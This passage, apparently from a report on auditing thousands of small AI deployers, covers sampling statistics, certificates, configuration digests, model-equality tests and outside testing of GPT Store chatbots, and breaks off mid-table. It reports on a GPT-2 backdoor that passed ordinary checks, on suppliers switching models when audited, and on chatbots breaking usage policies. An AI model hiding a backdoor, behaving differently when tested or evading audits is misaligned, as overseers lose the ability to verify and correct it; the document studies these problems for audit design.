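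Adu Bonsu recommends repeating the audit at each hospital, which is sensible for a model that predicts deaths. But the range alone does not establish how much the hospitals really differ. To measure that, an auditor has to separate differences between hospitals from chance variation within each one.

### A pilot test that measures likeness

The auditor can make this separation before committing the inspection budget. It picks deployers at random from the list, puts the same questions to each and marks every conversation as a pass or fail on one named fault. The results then have two sources of variation: some deployers fail more often than others, and any one deployer fails in some conversations and passes in others. The intraclass correlation is the between-deployer share of the total:

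intraclass correlation = between-deployer variance ÷ (between-deployer variance + within-deployer variance).

A high correlation means that conversations with the same deployer tend to have the same outcome because deployers differ from one another. A correlation near zero means that the deployers are alike.

Suppose the auditor has 20 conversations with each of 100 deployers, and 10% of all the conversations fail. If every deployer had the same 10% failure rate, about 12 would have no failures and about four would fail at least five times, by chance alone. If instead 27 deployers fail 37% of the time and the other 73 never fail, the overall rate is still 10%, but the variance of the deployers' observed failure rates would be about 0.030. Chance accounts for about 0.003 of that, and real differences between deployers account for the other 0.027. A pass-or-fail result with a 10% failure rate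 has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the correlation between conversations with the same deployer is 0.027 ÷ 0.09 = 0.3.

With 20 conversations per deployer and a correlation of 0.3 between conversations from the same deployer, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, a factor called the design effect. The 2,000 conversations therefore give about as much information as 300 independent ones. At a 10% failure rate, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 2,000 independent conversations.

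| Plan, at a correlation of 0.3 | Conversations | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deployers, 20 each | 2,000 | 6.7 | About 300 |
| 100 deployers, 100 each | 10,000 | 30.7 | About 330 |
| 400 deployers, 5 each | 2,000 | 2.2 | About 910 |
| 2,000 deployers, 1 each | 2,000 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

Holding five times as many conversations with the same 100 deployers adds almost nothing to the effective sample size, while spreading the original 2,000 over 400 deployers triples it. If the correlation between conversations with the same deployer were 0.01, the original 2,000 conversations with 100 deployers would be worth about 1,700 independent ones. Reaching another deployer is usually harder than holding another conversation, because it takes permission or another means of access, so the auditor needs to know the correlation to decide whether to seek access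 to more deployers.

These formulas come from survey statistics. Researchers have used similar calculations on language models, but not to compare separate organisations. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variation in test scores into the parts due to question difficulty, sensitivity to wording and differences between repeated runs. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses AI models to score classroom transcripts and divides the scoring errors among the model, the prompt, the scoring criterion and the transcript. An auditor can likewise ask each question more than once to separate hard questions from answers that vary by chance.

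### How far to trust the pilot

A pilot with few deployers gives a poor estimate of the correlation. If the true value is 0.3 and each deployer contributes 20 conversations, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.07 with 100 deployers and 0.22 with ten. The formula is only a rough guide for pass-or-fail results.

Faults in the test can make deployers look alike. Voroshilov discarded 51 trial runs after finding errors in his simulation, including one that returned the most compliant contacts first, so the agent rarely reached anyone ineligible. The same mistake in an auditor's software would let every deployer pass. Before the pilot, the auditor should run the questions on a deliberately faulty configuration and confirm that it fails.

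The pilot also needs to estimate a separate correlation for each fault, since pharmacies may be alike in how they handle private data but very different in how they filter doses. It will usually miss rare faults. In the running example, 100 deployers picked at random would include none of the 40 dangerous ones about 67% of the time. A correlation near zero would then apply only to the common faults and would not show whether the dangerous deployments are isolated cases.

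### One group, several kinds or no group verdict

There is no accepted cut-off for AI deployers, so the auditor should decide before the pilot how large a correlation it will tolerate and what it will do if the correlation is higher. Group certification schemes in other industries have their own rules on how alike members must be.

If the correlation is low, and its margin of error excludes values that would change the plan, the auditor can judge the deployers as one group for that fault by testing a few of them thoroughly. The group can still fail, because deployers that share a faulty template are also alike. The platform or the provider is then responsible for fixing the fault.

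If the correlation is high, the auditor should look for a known characteristic that explains it, such as the platform, the model version or the set-up date. Suppose all 27 failing deployers in the pilot are among the 30 that use one platform. Within that platform the correlation drops to about 0.06, and none of the other 70 deployers fail. The auditor can then split the population into these two kinds and give each its own verdict.

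The auditor has to know the characteristic for every deployer on the list to tell which kind the untested ones belong to. An auditor who tries many characteristics can easily find a pattern by chance, so the split should be checked on a fresh set of deployers. Each additional kind also takes a share of the 400 inspections, so eight kinds would get 50 each.

If the 27 deployers are scattered across platforms, versions and sectors, and nothing the auditor knows in advance distinguishes them, the auditor should not give a group verdict on that fault. It can still estimate how common the fault is from a large random sample and report on each deployer it inspected.

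## What can be known about a configuration without inspecting it

An auditor who can inspect only 400 of 10,000 deployers may still have some evidence about the running configurations of the other 9,600, such as a completed form, a supplier's security certificate or a provider's usage records. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from the easiest to falsify to the hardest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who could falsify it | Cost to a small firm | Does it cover the settings? |
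|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | What the firm claims on one date | Whoever fills in the form | An hour or two | Yes, but unchecked |
| Supplier's certificate | That an outside auditor examined the supplier's controls | The supplier, or a careless or dishonest auditor | Nothing | No |
| Provider and platform records | What traffic passed through, and which platform switches were on | The provider or platform, or a deployer that moves traffic elsewhere | Nothing in money, some privacy | Partly |
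| Configuration digest and audit trail | Whether recorded settings have changed, and when | Whoever runs the recording software | Little, if the platform builds it in | Yes, if it is taken from the running system |
| Statistical test of the model | Whether a service answers like the claimed model | A supplier that recognises the test and switches models | Nothing, because the auditor pays | No |
| Hardware attestation | Which software started on a genuine chip | The chip's maker, or an attacker who breaks its protection | Little through a platform, too much alone | Only those that the chip measures |

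Evidence that is hard to fake may still not show whether a deployment is dangerous. For example, an auditor can be nearly certain which model a pharmacy's chatbot runs on but not know whether its dose filter is on. The lower rows of the table are therefore not always the most useful for finding dangerous deployments.

### What deployers state about themselves

A self-declaration is a deployer's statement about its own configuration, usually on a questionnaire. Every deployer that accepts a provider's usage policy has already made one by promising to follow the provider's rules.

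Those rules can be strict for high-stakes uses. Anthropic's September 2025 policy listed healthcare, law, insurance, finance, employment and housing among its high-risk fields. If a product gives consumers advice in one of these fields, a qualified professional must review the output before consumers receive it, and the firm must disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional was involved, and automated high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas unless a human reviewed them. The pharmacy chain would probably break Anthropic's rule, because its pharmacist reads doubtful conversations the next morning, when the customer may already have taken the medicine.

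Both companies monitor traffic for abuse and can suspend customers, but neither policy described a routine check that the required professional exists. Both revise their policies often, so an auditor should work from the current text.

The best test of such declarations on AI products comes from OpenAI's GPT Store. If a customised chatbot there, called a GPT, sends data to an outside service, its creator has to list each item it sends in a machine-readable specification and link to a privacy policy. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) gathered 343,122 GPTs and kept the 5,286 that used an outside service and had readable specifications. They trained a classifier to recognise personal data among the 44,102 listed items, then used software and a language model to compare those items with the policies.

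| Privacy policy compared with the data sent | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every type of data | 792 | 15.0% |
| Covers some types, or only in vague terms | 2,258 | 42.7% |
| Missing, unreachable or silent about the data | 2,004 | 37.9% |
| Not in English, so left out of the comparison | 232 | 4.4% |

The 15% figure overstates how often creators disclose the personal data their GPTs send. According to the paper, 753 of the 792 GPTs with complete policies sent no personal data. About 3,900 GPTs sent at least one item of personal data, and only the remaining 39, or about 1% of them, disclosed everything.

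Many of the failures look like carelessness. Carrillo and colleagues found 388 links to Google's privacy policy or other Google pages, 142 links to Canadian government pages and 379 policies from a single online generator. Some creators also believed in safeguards that did not exist. One wrote in the specification that names should be masked before the user's message was sent on. The researchers built a small service with the same kind of instruction, typed in personal details and received the whole message unmasked. An honest creator would have declared that safeguard on a form, and an auditor would have seen it in the specification.

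The researchers observed real traffic for only three such services. For the rest, they compared one statement by the creator with another, more technical one. Their classifier scored 87% on a standard accuracy measure, and the language model matched policy terms correctly in 88% of checked cases, so some of the mismatches are measurement errors. Most of the 343,122 GPTs came from a dataset that others had compiled, and the researchers' own collection dates from April 2024. Many GPT creators may have little experience of data protection, and a firm that signs an auditor's form, with a penalty for false answers, may well take more care.

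An earlier study of the same platform, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, found even less disclosure. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) counted the connections to outside services rather than the GPTs that use them, and judged that only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collect. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibits, and were still available on the platform even though the violation was visible in their specifications.

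A questionnaire that reports no safeguard gap may be only weak evidence that a deployer is safe. Suppose all 500 flagged deployers in the running example return a questionnaire. Of the 30 dangerous ones, 24 wrongly state that their safeguards work and six admit a gap. Of the other 470, 47 report a gap that turns out to be harmless. Of the 447 deployers that report no gap, 24 are dangerous, or 5.4%, compared with 6% of the whole flagged group. Of the 53 that report a gap, six are dangerous, or 11%.

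These error rates are invented, and only inspections would reveal the real ones. The auditor can reduce honest mistakes by asking firms for evidence of their configurations instead of their opinions. The pharmacy could send the full text of its instructions, a copy of its settings page and the chatbot's answers to three set questions about doses. A dishonest firm can edit all of these, but a firm that wrongly believes its filter is on will probably discover the mistake while gathering them.

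### Certificates that belong to the supplier

When asked about safeguards, a small deployer often forwards its supplier's certificate. A common example is a SOC 2 report, used for cloud computing and other outsourced services. For this report, an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls, meaning its rules and technical measures, for security and sometimes for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

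A SOC 2 report often lists "complementary user entity controls", which are measures that the service company assumes its customers will take and without which its own controls may not achieve their purpose. A model provider might expect customers to keep their access keys secret, remove former employees' accounts and choose suitable data storage settings. The accounting firm states in its opinion that it did not test these measures. A provider can therefore receive a clean report even if a customer has exposed its access key on a public web page.

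The report may also leave out the service company's own suppliers. The chatbot platform's report could exclude the model provider, whose report could exclude the cloud company. The pharmacy that uses the chatbot can then produce three genuine reports, although none of the three accounting firms has examined the pharmacy's settings. A SOC 2 examination also does not normally assess whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines.

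The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to obtain a provider's SOC 2 Type II report or a similar certificate, if one exists, and to confirm that it covers the environments where the provider trains and runs its models. They also call for an independent assessment at least once a year that includes material changes. An auditor of deployers can check a report's scope in the same way, but even a report that passes this check covers only what the provider controls.

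A supplier's certificate costs the deployer nothing, but a report on the deployer's own controls typically costs tens of thousands of dollars for preparation and examination, so few small deployers are likely to have one. The auditor should request the supplier's report directly from the supplier, because the deployer could alter a forwarded copy. It is harder to guard against a report whose examination was never properly done.

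According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous Substack post accused Delve, a start-up that sold automated help with SOC 2 and with American and European privacy rules, of producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. The allegations remain unproven, but at least three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, said they were moving to competitors. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* puts the number of customers involved in the hundreds. It adds that nobody can tell how widespread such practices are, but that they are probably not the norm.

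The case matters for an audit of thousands of deployers because their certificates may share a source. If 2,000 of the 10,000 relied on the same compliance firm and its work proved worthless, all 2,000 certificates would lose their value. An auditor should therefore record who prepared and who signed each certificate, and not count reports from one source as independent evidence. The auditor can also compare the reports with one another. Identical descriptions of a standard control prove little, as Delve's defence suggests, but identical test dates, sample sizes and results at unrelated companies would need an explanation.

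Mondaq recommends asking what a report covers, when testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the examiner was. It also suggests treating "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations as a reason for curiosity.

### What providers and platforms can see

A provider's records come from the service itself, so they don't depend on what the deployer reports. For each request, the provider normally knows the account, the date, the model version, the instructions, the tools the model may use and the answer. The records cover only what happens on the provider's servers, so they miss checks made elsewhere, such as a pharmacy's dose filter or its pharmacist's review. If deployers use the model through a platform, the records may show only the platform's account, with all its customers' traffic mixed together. The provider has no such records for a downloaded model.

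Privacy limits what an auditor can obtain even when the data exist. One solution is to share summaries instead of conversations. Clio, which Anthropic's researchers described in December 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and discards groups too small to hide the people in them. An auditor could use such summaries to learn, for example, that a tenth of a provider's traffic concerns health. But rare uses are the most likely to disappear. If the system discarded every group with fewer than 50 accounts, it would discard the 40 dangerous deployments in the running example even if it had sorted them perfectly into one group.

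A provider could give each account a use category, such as retail or health, based on what its users ask. The auditor could then notice that a shop's chatbot receives many questions about medicines, even if the shop sincerely considers its use low-risk. The category would indicate how risky the use is but not what safeguards are in place, because a clinic where a nurse reads every answer may generate the same traffic as a clinic without that check.

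Abuse flags mark accounts whose traffic resembles fraud, hacking or another banned use, so they would rarely catch a pharmacy that has switched off its filter. An auditor should not count a clean abuse record as evidence of good settings.

The platform that sells the chatbot often has better information than the model's provider. It records whether each customer's filter is on, so a single database query could list all the pharmacies that have turned it off. One request would give the auditor evidence about a thousand deployers, though the auditor would still have to test that the switch works, preferably on a live product. Similarly, Carrillo and colleagues could study 5,286 GPTs remotely because each product's specification was available in a standard form.

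Providers and platforms can also falsify their records or choose which ones to share. They have a motive to do so, because they earn money from the deployers and a long list of dangerous customers would embarrass them. A deployer can mislead the auditor more simply by sending its high-stakes traffic through an account with another provider. The records cost a small firm no money, but its customers' conversations become evidence in an audit the customers may not know about.

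### Making a false description of use expensive

Declarations and traffic records are more useful together, because the records can expose a false declaration. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes a penalty based on comparing the two. He proves results about a simplified deployer and tests them only in simulation, not on a language model or real deployment.

In one scheme, a deployer declares what mixture of questions its product receives. An auditor then tests the product on 400 questions drawn from that mixture and certifies it if it fails no more than 11, which is convincing evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A deployer can improve its chance of passing by declaring that it receives mostly easy questions.

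Suppose the pharmacy chatbot fails on 1% of questions about the shop and 15% of questions about medicines. If 60% of its questions concern the shop and 40% concern medicines, its true failure rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 15% = 6.6%. But the pharmacy declares that 95% concern the shop and 5% concern medicines, which gives a failure rate of 1.7%. The chatbot would pass a test on the declared mixture about 96% of the time, but would pass a test on the real mixture less than 0.1% of the time.

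The penalty makes this lie costly. A provider or platform that sees the real questions sorts them by type and scores the declaration against each one. The score for one question is

S = Σ (declared share of each type − x)²,

where x is 1 for the type that the question belongs to and 0 for every other type. Under the false declaration, a question about the shop scores (0.95 − 1)² + (0.05 − 0)² = 0.005, and a question about medicines scores (0.95 − 0)² + (0.05 − 1)² = 1.805. With 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, the average is 0.725. An honest declaration would have averaged 0.48, and no other declaration would average less. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

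The deployer pays a penalty equal to its average score times a penalty weight, measured in units of the certificate's value. At a weight of 1, lying adds 0.245 to the pharmacy's penalty and raises its chance of certification by about 0.96, so lying is profitable. At a weight of 10, lying adds 2.45 to the penalty, more than twice the value of the certificate.

deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight types of question, random failure rates between 1% and 12%, and a deployer that always chose the most profitable declaration. In 421 of them the true failure rate exceeded 5%, so certifying them would be a false certification.

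| Penalty weight | Deployments for which honesty paid best | Probability of false certification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 0.457 |
| 1 | 38.0% | 0.342 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.150 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 0.012 |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.002 |
| 20 | 91.4% | 0.002 |

The test would certify 0.2% of bad deployments even if every deployer were honest, so raising the weight above 10 gains almost nothing. Many deployers still lie at that weight, but only slightly. For very small lies, the benefit grows in proportion to the lie while the penalty grows with its square, so some tiny lie usually still benefits the deployer. In one simulated deployment, full honesty was the best strategy only at a weight of 939. deVadoss concludes that a regulator should choose the weight based on how much hidden failure it will tolerate.

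The scheme has a flaw for small firms because honest deployers also pay. Even with an honest declaration, the pharmacy's average score is 0.48, so at a weight of 10 it would owe 4.8 times the value of the certificate. No sensible firm would apply. This does not show up in the simulation because its deployers cannot opt out. The regulator could refund the unavoidable part of the charge, which can be estimated from the real traffic. Because that part does not depend on what the deployer declared, the refund would not change the incentive to be honest.

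The scheme also depends on somebody seeing the traffic and sorting it correctly. deVadoss accepts that the penalty cannot work where nobody observes real use, which excludes most models that people download. He expects cloud companies, platforms and app stores to observe it, and leaves open who would supervise them. If their software mistook a third of the medicine questions for stock enquiries, an honest pharmacy would be penalized. So would a firm that had never counted its customers' questions and guessed wrong in good faith. Even if the scheme worked, it would only produce an accurate description of what people ask, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the filter was on.

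### Proving that a configuration has not changed

A digest, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter in the file gives a different digest, and with a modern method nobody can practically build a second file that matches. An auditor who keeps the digest of a pharmacy's configuration from March can check in May whether the pharmacy still has the same file, without storing or reading it.

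deVadoss ties every certificate to a digest of the model version, instructions, tools, memory and resource limits, and treats any change as the end of the certificate. That would be too strict for most small products. The pharmacy's stock list changes several times a day, and the certificate would expire with it. A practical version would calculate one digest for the safeguards, another for the instructions and a third for the data sources, with different consequences when each one changes.

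Digests would also help show whether deployers are alike. Suppose a thousand pharmacies on one platform have only 60 different safeguard digests. The auditor then has 60 sets of safeguards to consider, and an inspection of one pharmacy's settings applies to every other pharmacy with the same digest, though not to how each pharmacy's staff use the product. If the platform calculated the digest over text that includes each pharmacy's name and address, all thousand would differ and the comparison would be useless. I know of no published audit that has grouped AI deployers in this way.

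A digest does not prove that the file behind it is in use. The pharmacy could submit the digest of a file with the filter on and run another file with the filter off. deVadoss therefore wants the platform to operate the software that compares the running configuration with the declared one. He also notes that such software detects only departures from what the deployer declared, and misses assumptions that nobody wrote down. Nor does a digest show the quality of a configuration, since one with no safeguards also has a valid digest.

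An audit trail adds a history to the digest. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a time-stamped record of every change to a system, including its instructions, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules, along with approvals, waivers and the names of those responsible. In one of the paper's invented cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions were live that day and who had approved them, but the evidence is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

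Auditors want the record to be tamper-evident, meaning that later alterations can be detected. A common method is to include in each entry the digest of the previous one, so that changing one entry invalidates every entry after it. A firm that controls the whole record could still rebuild it undetected unless it regularly deposits the latest digest with someone else. The record will also lack any change that the software failed to log.

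Ojewale and colleagues provide free software for keeping such a trail and describe the effort of adding it as minimal. That may be true for a bank with engineers, but the pharmacy manager changes the filter by clicking on the platform's page, so only the platform can record the click. A trail would be most valuable for the pharmacy that passed a check in March and switched its filter off in May, because it would record the date of the change.

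Hardware attestation is the strongest proof that a particular piece of software is running. Some processors can load a program into a protected area and sign a digest of it with a key built into the chip. If the digest matches that of an approved version, an auditor who trusts the chip's maker knows that the approved program started on a genuine machine. Researchers have broken the protection on several such chips, though the attacks usually take skill and often physical access.

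Attestation covers only what the chip measured. If the program reads the pharmacy's filter setting from a database after it starts, the signed digest is the same whether the filter is on or off. To cover the filter, the platform would have to run it inside the protected area and design its software to measure the settings too and report them with the signature. Even then, the chip could not measure whether a pharmacist reads the doubtful conversations.

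### Testing which model gives the answers

A deployer may believe it uses one model while its supplier serves another, or a cheaper, compressed version of the same one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) introduces a test for this that needs only the ability to send questions. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets could come from the same source.

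The test compares answers position by position, counting how often two answers to the same question have the same word or word fragment in the same place. It then calculates

distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and the distance is near zero. If the service has altered the model, answers match less often across the sets and the distance grows. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the auditor repeatedly compares the reference with itself.

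Gao and colleagues simulated the test with 25 questions and an average of ten answers each. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, it detected a typical alteration, such as compression or a hidden watermark in the text, 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker against mild compression. A harder version compared characters, because different models split words differently, and it caught one compressed model only 7% of the time, hardly more than the false-alarm rate.

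Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released, and each test cost less than a dollar. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would flag one or two of the 31 by chance. Some differences were larger than substituting an entirely different model would have produced. A difference does not prove deceit, since a company may have compressed a model to save money or made a mistake in its software.

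The auditor needs a reference copy of the model, which it can download for Llama but not for a closed model such as GPT or Claude. For closed models, it can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which reveals a change but not whether the original model was the right one.

These tests verify the model but not its settings. If the auditor sent the same questions to the pharmacy's chatbot, the instructions alone would change its answers, and the test would flag almost every configured product. The auditor could instead load the pharmacy's declared instructions, documents and filter into a copy of the system, send the same questions to the copy and the live chatbot, and compare the answers. A clear difference would mean that the declaration is false or out of date. Gao and colleagues did not test this extension, and it would work only if the questions triggered the safeguard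 in doubt, since questions about opening hours would get the same answers with the dose filter on or off.

The choice of questions also largely determined the results in *Trust from afar*, which tested altered versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One version contained a backdoor, which made it misbehave only when a question included a hidden trigger. It passed every ordinary set of questions, but a single question designed around the trigger exposed it. The paper also points out that no statistical test can by itself rule out the possibility that a supplier recognises an audit and switches to the honest model until the audit ends.

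The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents. The supplier commits in advance to one model and attaches to every answer a proof that this model produced it. Results on GPT-2 do not establish whether this would be practical for a large commercial model. Even if it were, the proof would not cover any filter or edit that the pharmacy applied afterwards.

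An auditor also has to know which version of a service a declaration described. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) recommends recovering old copies of a model's public specification from web archives and comparing them with the current page. In its main case, the amount of text the model could handle at once grew from 1,048,576 to 1,310,720 tokens (words or word fragments) between the preview and the final version. An auditor who tested the preview against the later specification could wrongly conclude that it was a different model. Archiving each deployer's declaration with its date takes almost no effort and prevents the same mistake.

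### The test copy and the live system

Technical evidence can be genuine and still describe the wrong system. Software companies usually keep a staging version, a copy on which they try out changes before customers see them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a staging configuration as a stand-in for the deployed system without establishing that the two match and that the deployed one will stay stable long enough for the conclusions to hold. The paper is about audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. It lists instructions, filters, search sources, tool access, memory and monitoring thresholds among the parts that can change while the model stays the same, and notes that a change may reach only some users or apply only at certain times of day.

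The warning applies at least as strongly to small deployers, who will often find it easiest to give an auditor a demonstration account. Suppose the chatbot platform sets up this account for the pharmacy chain with the template's default settings. In the demonstration account, the dose filter is on, the digest matches the platform's approved version, the audit trail is complete and the model is the right one, but the pharmacy has switched the filter off on its public website.

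The auditor should ask the platform to calculate the digest from the live system at times the pharmacy does not know in advance, and should compare the result with the digest of the configuration it examined. If the platform cannot do this, the auditor can send the same dozen questions about doses to the demonstration account and to the public website. Different answers would reveal a problem, but a dozen matching answers would not prove that the settings are the same.

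## Testing deployed products from the outside

Many deployers put their chatbot on a public website, where an auditor can question it as any customer would. The auditor does not need to see the settings, and because the answers come from the live system, a deployer cannot mislead the auditor with a demonstration account. Researchers have run such tests on hundreds of AI products at a time.

### The procedure

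Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of a thousand pharmacy chatbots give unsafe answers about medicines.

1. Find the products. Software searches the web or the platform's directory for pharmacies with a chat window, and a person removes duplicates and chatbots that only take bookings.
2. Write questions that fit each product. A question about mixing two painkillers suits a pharmacy but would be wasted on a letting agent. A language model can draft questions from each product's public description, and a person should read a selection of them.
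3. Ask the questions as an ordinary user. Software opens the page, types each question in a fresh session and saves the answer with the date.
4. Grade the answers. A second language model reads each question and answer alongside a written rule, and marks a pass or a fail.
5. Check the grader. People who know the subject mark a random selection of the same answers without seeing the model's marks.
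6. Count the failing products, using a definition of failure that the auditor fixed before the first question.

The definition in the last step can greatly change the result. If every pharmacy's chatbot gives a bad answer 10% of the time, 10% of all answers are bad. But if one bad answer is enough to fail a product, 41% of the pharmacies will fail a five-question test, and 88% will fail a 20-question test. An auditor should therefore not compare failure rates from tests of different lengths.

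### The test of 782 customised chatbots

In the study that traced most violations to the base model, Rodriguez and colleagues followed this procedure in OpenAI's GPT Store. They chose three areas that OpenAI's usage policies restrict: romantic companionship, invasion of other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. They searched the store for related words, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". The search took less than 25 minutes and returned 821 chatbots. They dropped 19 that had no description and 20 that hit technical errors, which left 782.

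OpenAI's GPT-4o read each chatbot's title and description and wrote ten questions for it. Five asked directly for something the policy bans, and five set the request in a fictional scene. Three of the researchers marked the same 30 answers to test whether people agree on what counts as a violation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.826 on the direct questions and 0.126 on the fictional ones. They dropped the fictional questions from the main test, which was sensible, because nobody can check a grader against human verdicts that agree little more than chance.

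GPT-4o also graded the answers. OpenAI's policies are brief, so the researchers first expanded them into detailed rules. The single sentence against academic dishonesty, for example, became a list that includes ghostwriting, completing exams and inventing citations. A chatbot failed if any of its five answers broke the rules.

| Policy area | Chatbots with at least one violation |
|---|---|
| Romantic companionship | 98.0% |
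| Academic dishonesty | About two-thirds |
| Privacy and cybersecurity | 7.4% |
| All 782 | 58.7% (459 chatbots) |

The 58.7% is the failure rate of the chatbots tested, not of the GPT Store as a whole. A search for "girlfriend" mostly returns chatbots that the policy prohibits, and the researchers tested no travel planners or recipe assistants. The figure also depends on how many chatbots came from each area. If half had come from cybersecurity and a quarter from each of the other two, the same three rates would have produced about 45%.

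The grader reached an F1 score of 0.975 against human verdicts. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were violations with the share of violations that the grader caught, and a perfect score is 1. But the check used only 40 answers, all marked by one person. The reported accuracy corresponds to one mistake in 40, which is consistent with a true error rate between about 0.1% and 13%.

Small error rates matter here because one flagged answer was enough to fail a chatbot. If the grader wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, about 12% of faultless chatbots would fail at least one of five questions. Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity chatbots failed, so even if every failure was a grading mistake, the grader wrongly flagged no more than about 1.5% of acceptable answers. If it was equally reliable in the other two areas, correcting for false alarms would lower the overall failure rate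 only to about 55%. The choice of categories is a much bigger problem than grading errors.

The researchers regard 58.7% as a lower bound for the chatbots they tested, since longer conversations and trickier requests would probably expose more violations. Even direct questions could get different responses depending on their wording. One cybersecurity chatbot refused to help build a monitoring tool when the request said the target had not consented, but helped when the request didn't mention consent. An academic chatbot, which its creator advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request.

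The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company expressed interest but asked them to report each chatbot through a public form, which the researchers considered unfeasible for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the reported chatbots had disappeared from the store, about 1.5% of the 459 that failed. Some of the seven had simulated romantic partners or helped with hacking. An auditor who wants faults fixed should agree with the platform beforehand on how to report them in bulk.

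Writing the questions and grading the answers cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot. The researchers estimate that a five-minute review by a person would cost about $1.25. At 1.3 cents each, an auditor could grade all 10,000 deployers in the running example for about $130. Questioning the chatbots takes longer because the store allowed 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, one account would need nearly ten days to ask 782 chatbots five questions each.

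The researchers acknowledge that automating the store's web page also broke OpenAI's terms of service, and they left that part of their software out of the public release. A commercial auditor should get the platform's permission without telling individual deployers when it will test them.

### Medical chatbots and their popularity

Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, ran a similar test on medical chatbots. In January 2026 they searched the GPT Store for 171 medical terms and found 9,245 chatbots. They read the descriptions and removed 3,012 as irrelevant, leaving 6,233. About 86% of these had fewer than 100 conversations, and 91% had no user rating. One creator had published 690 of them, so an auditor would want to check whether they all share the same instructions.

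The researchers tested 1,500 of the 6,233 chatbots: the 1,000 most used, 250 picked at random from the middle of the usage ranking, and 250 from the bottom. They asked each chatbot a diagnostic question from a medical exam benchmark five times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy, completeness and related qualities. About 25% of the chatbots scored 0.8 or lower.

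The team put the audit's running time at 73 hours. At that pace, testing all 6,233 products would have taken about 13 days, but the team had estimated more than a year when they decided to test only some of them. An auditor should therefore time a small trial run before deciding whether to sample.

People checked the scores for 300 chatbots and agreed with the automated verdict in 90.5% to 94.0% of cases. The paper does not describe these reviewers as clinicians, which matters for answers about diagnosis. An agreement rate also does not show whether the grader fails too many products or too few. If a grader fails 25% of products and agrees with people on 92%, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 17%, if every disagreement is a false alarm, to 33%, if every one is a missed fault.

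The researchers found that the five chatbots with a factual score of zero had declined to give medical advice. For many pharmacies, refusing would be the correct answer. The auditor has to decide before grading whether a refusal is a pass, a fail or a separate result. Otherwise, a cautious deployer may get the worst score in the population.

Popularity did not predict factual quality. The share of chatbots scoring below 0.8 was 25% among the most used, 22% among those in the middle and 30% among the least used. Among the top 1,000, the correlation between the number of conversations and the accuracy score was −0.03, and reviews predicted accuracy no better. Each score rests on a single question, and this noise pulls correlations toward zero, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found almost no link between a chatbot's number of chats and its compliance.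 An auditor therefore cannot skip popular products on the assumption that their users would have noticed the faults.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also report that 49.8% of the chatbots violated OpenAI's usage policies. Gemini classified the chatbots from their names, descriptions and suggested opening questions, not their answers, so the figure describes how creators advertise their products. It also overweights popular chatbots, which supplied two-thirds of the sample but make up only 16% of the 6,233 chatbots. The rate was 54.3% in the most popular group, 48.0% in the middle group and 33.6% in the least popular. Weighting each group by its real size would give an overall rate between 37% and 49%, depending on where the middle group ends.

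### When one average covers different products

A pooled rate is misleading if the products behind it are very different, as *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) shows. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for harms listed in a Canadian online safety bill, such as incitement to violence and encouraging children to harm themselves. One language model played a user who opened with a harmless topic and pressed for one of ten harmful outputs over as many as 20 turns, in English and in French. Another model judged whether the chatbot had complied in full.

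The researchers tested the public app of each of the four products. For three of them, they also tested the developer interface, which other companies use to build their own products. They ran 60 conversations with each of the seven systems. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Conversations that produced the harmful output | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, public app | 40 of 60 | 67% |
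| Gemini, developer interface | 37 of 60 | 62% |
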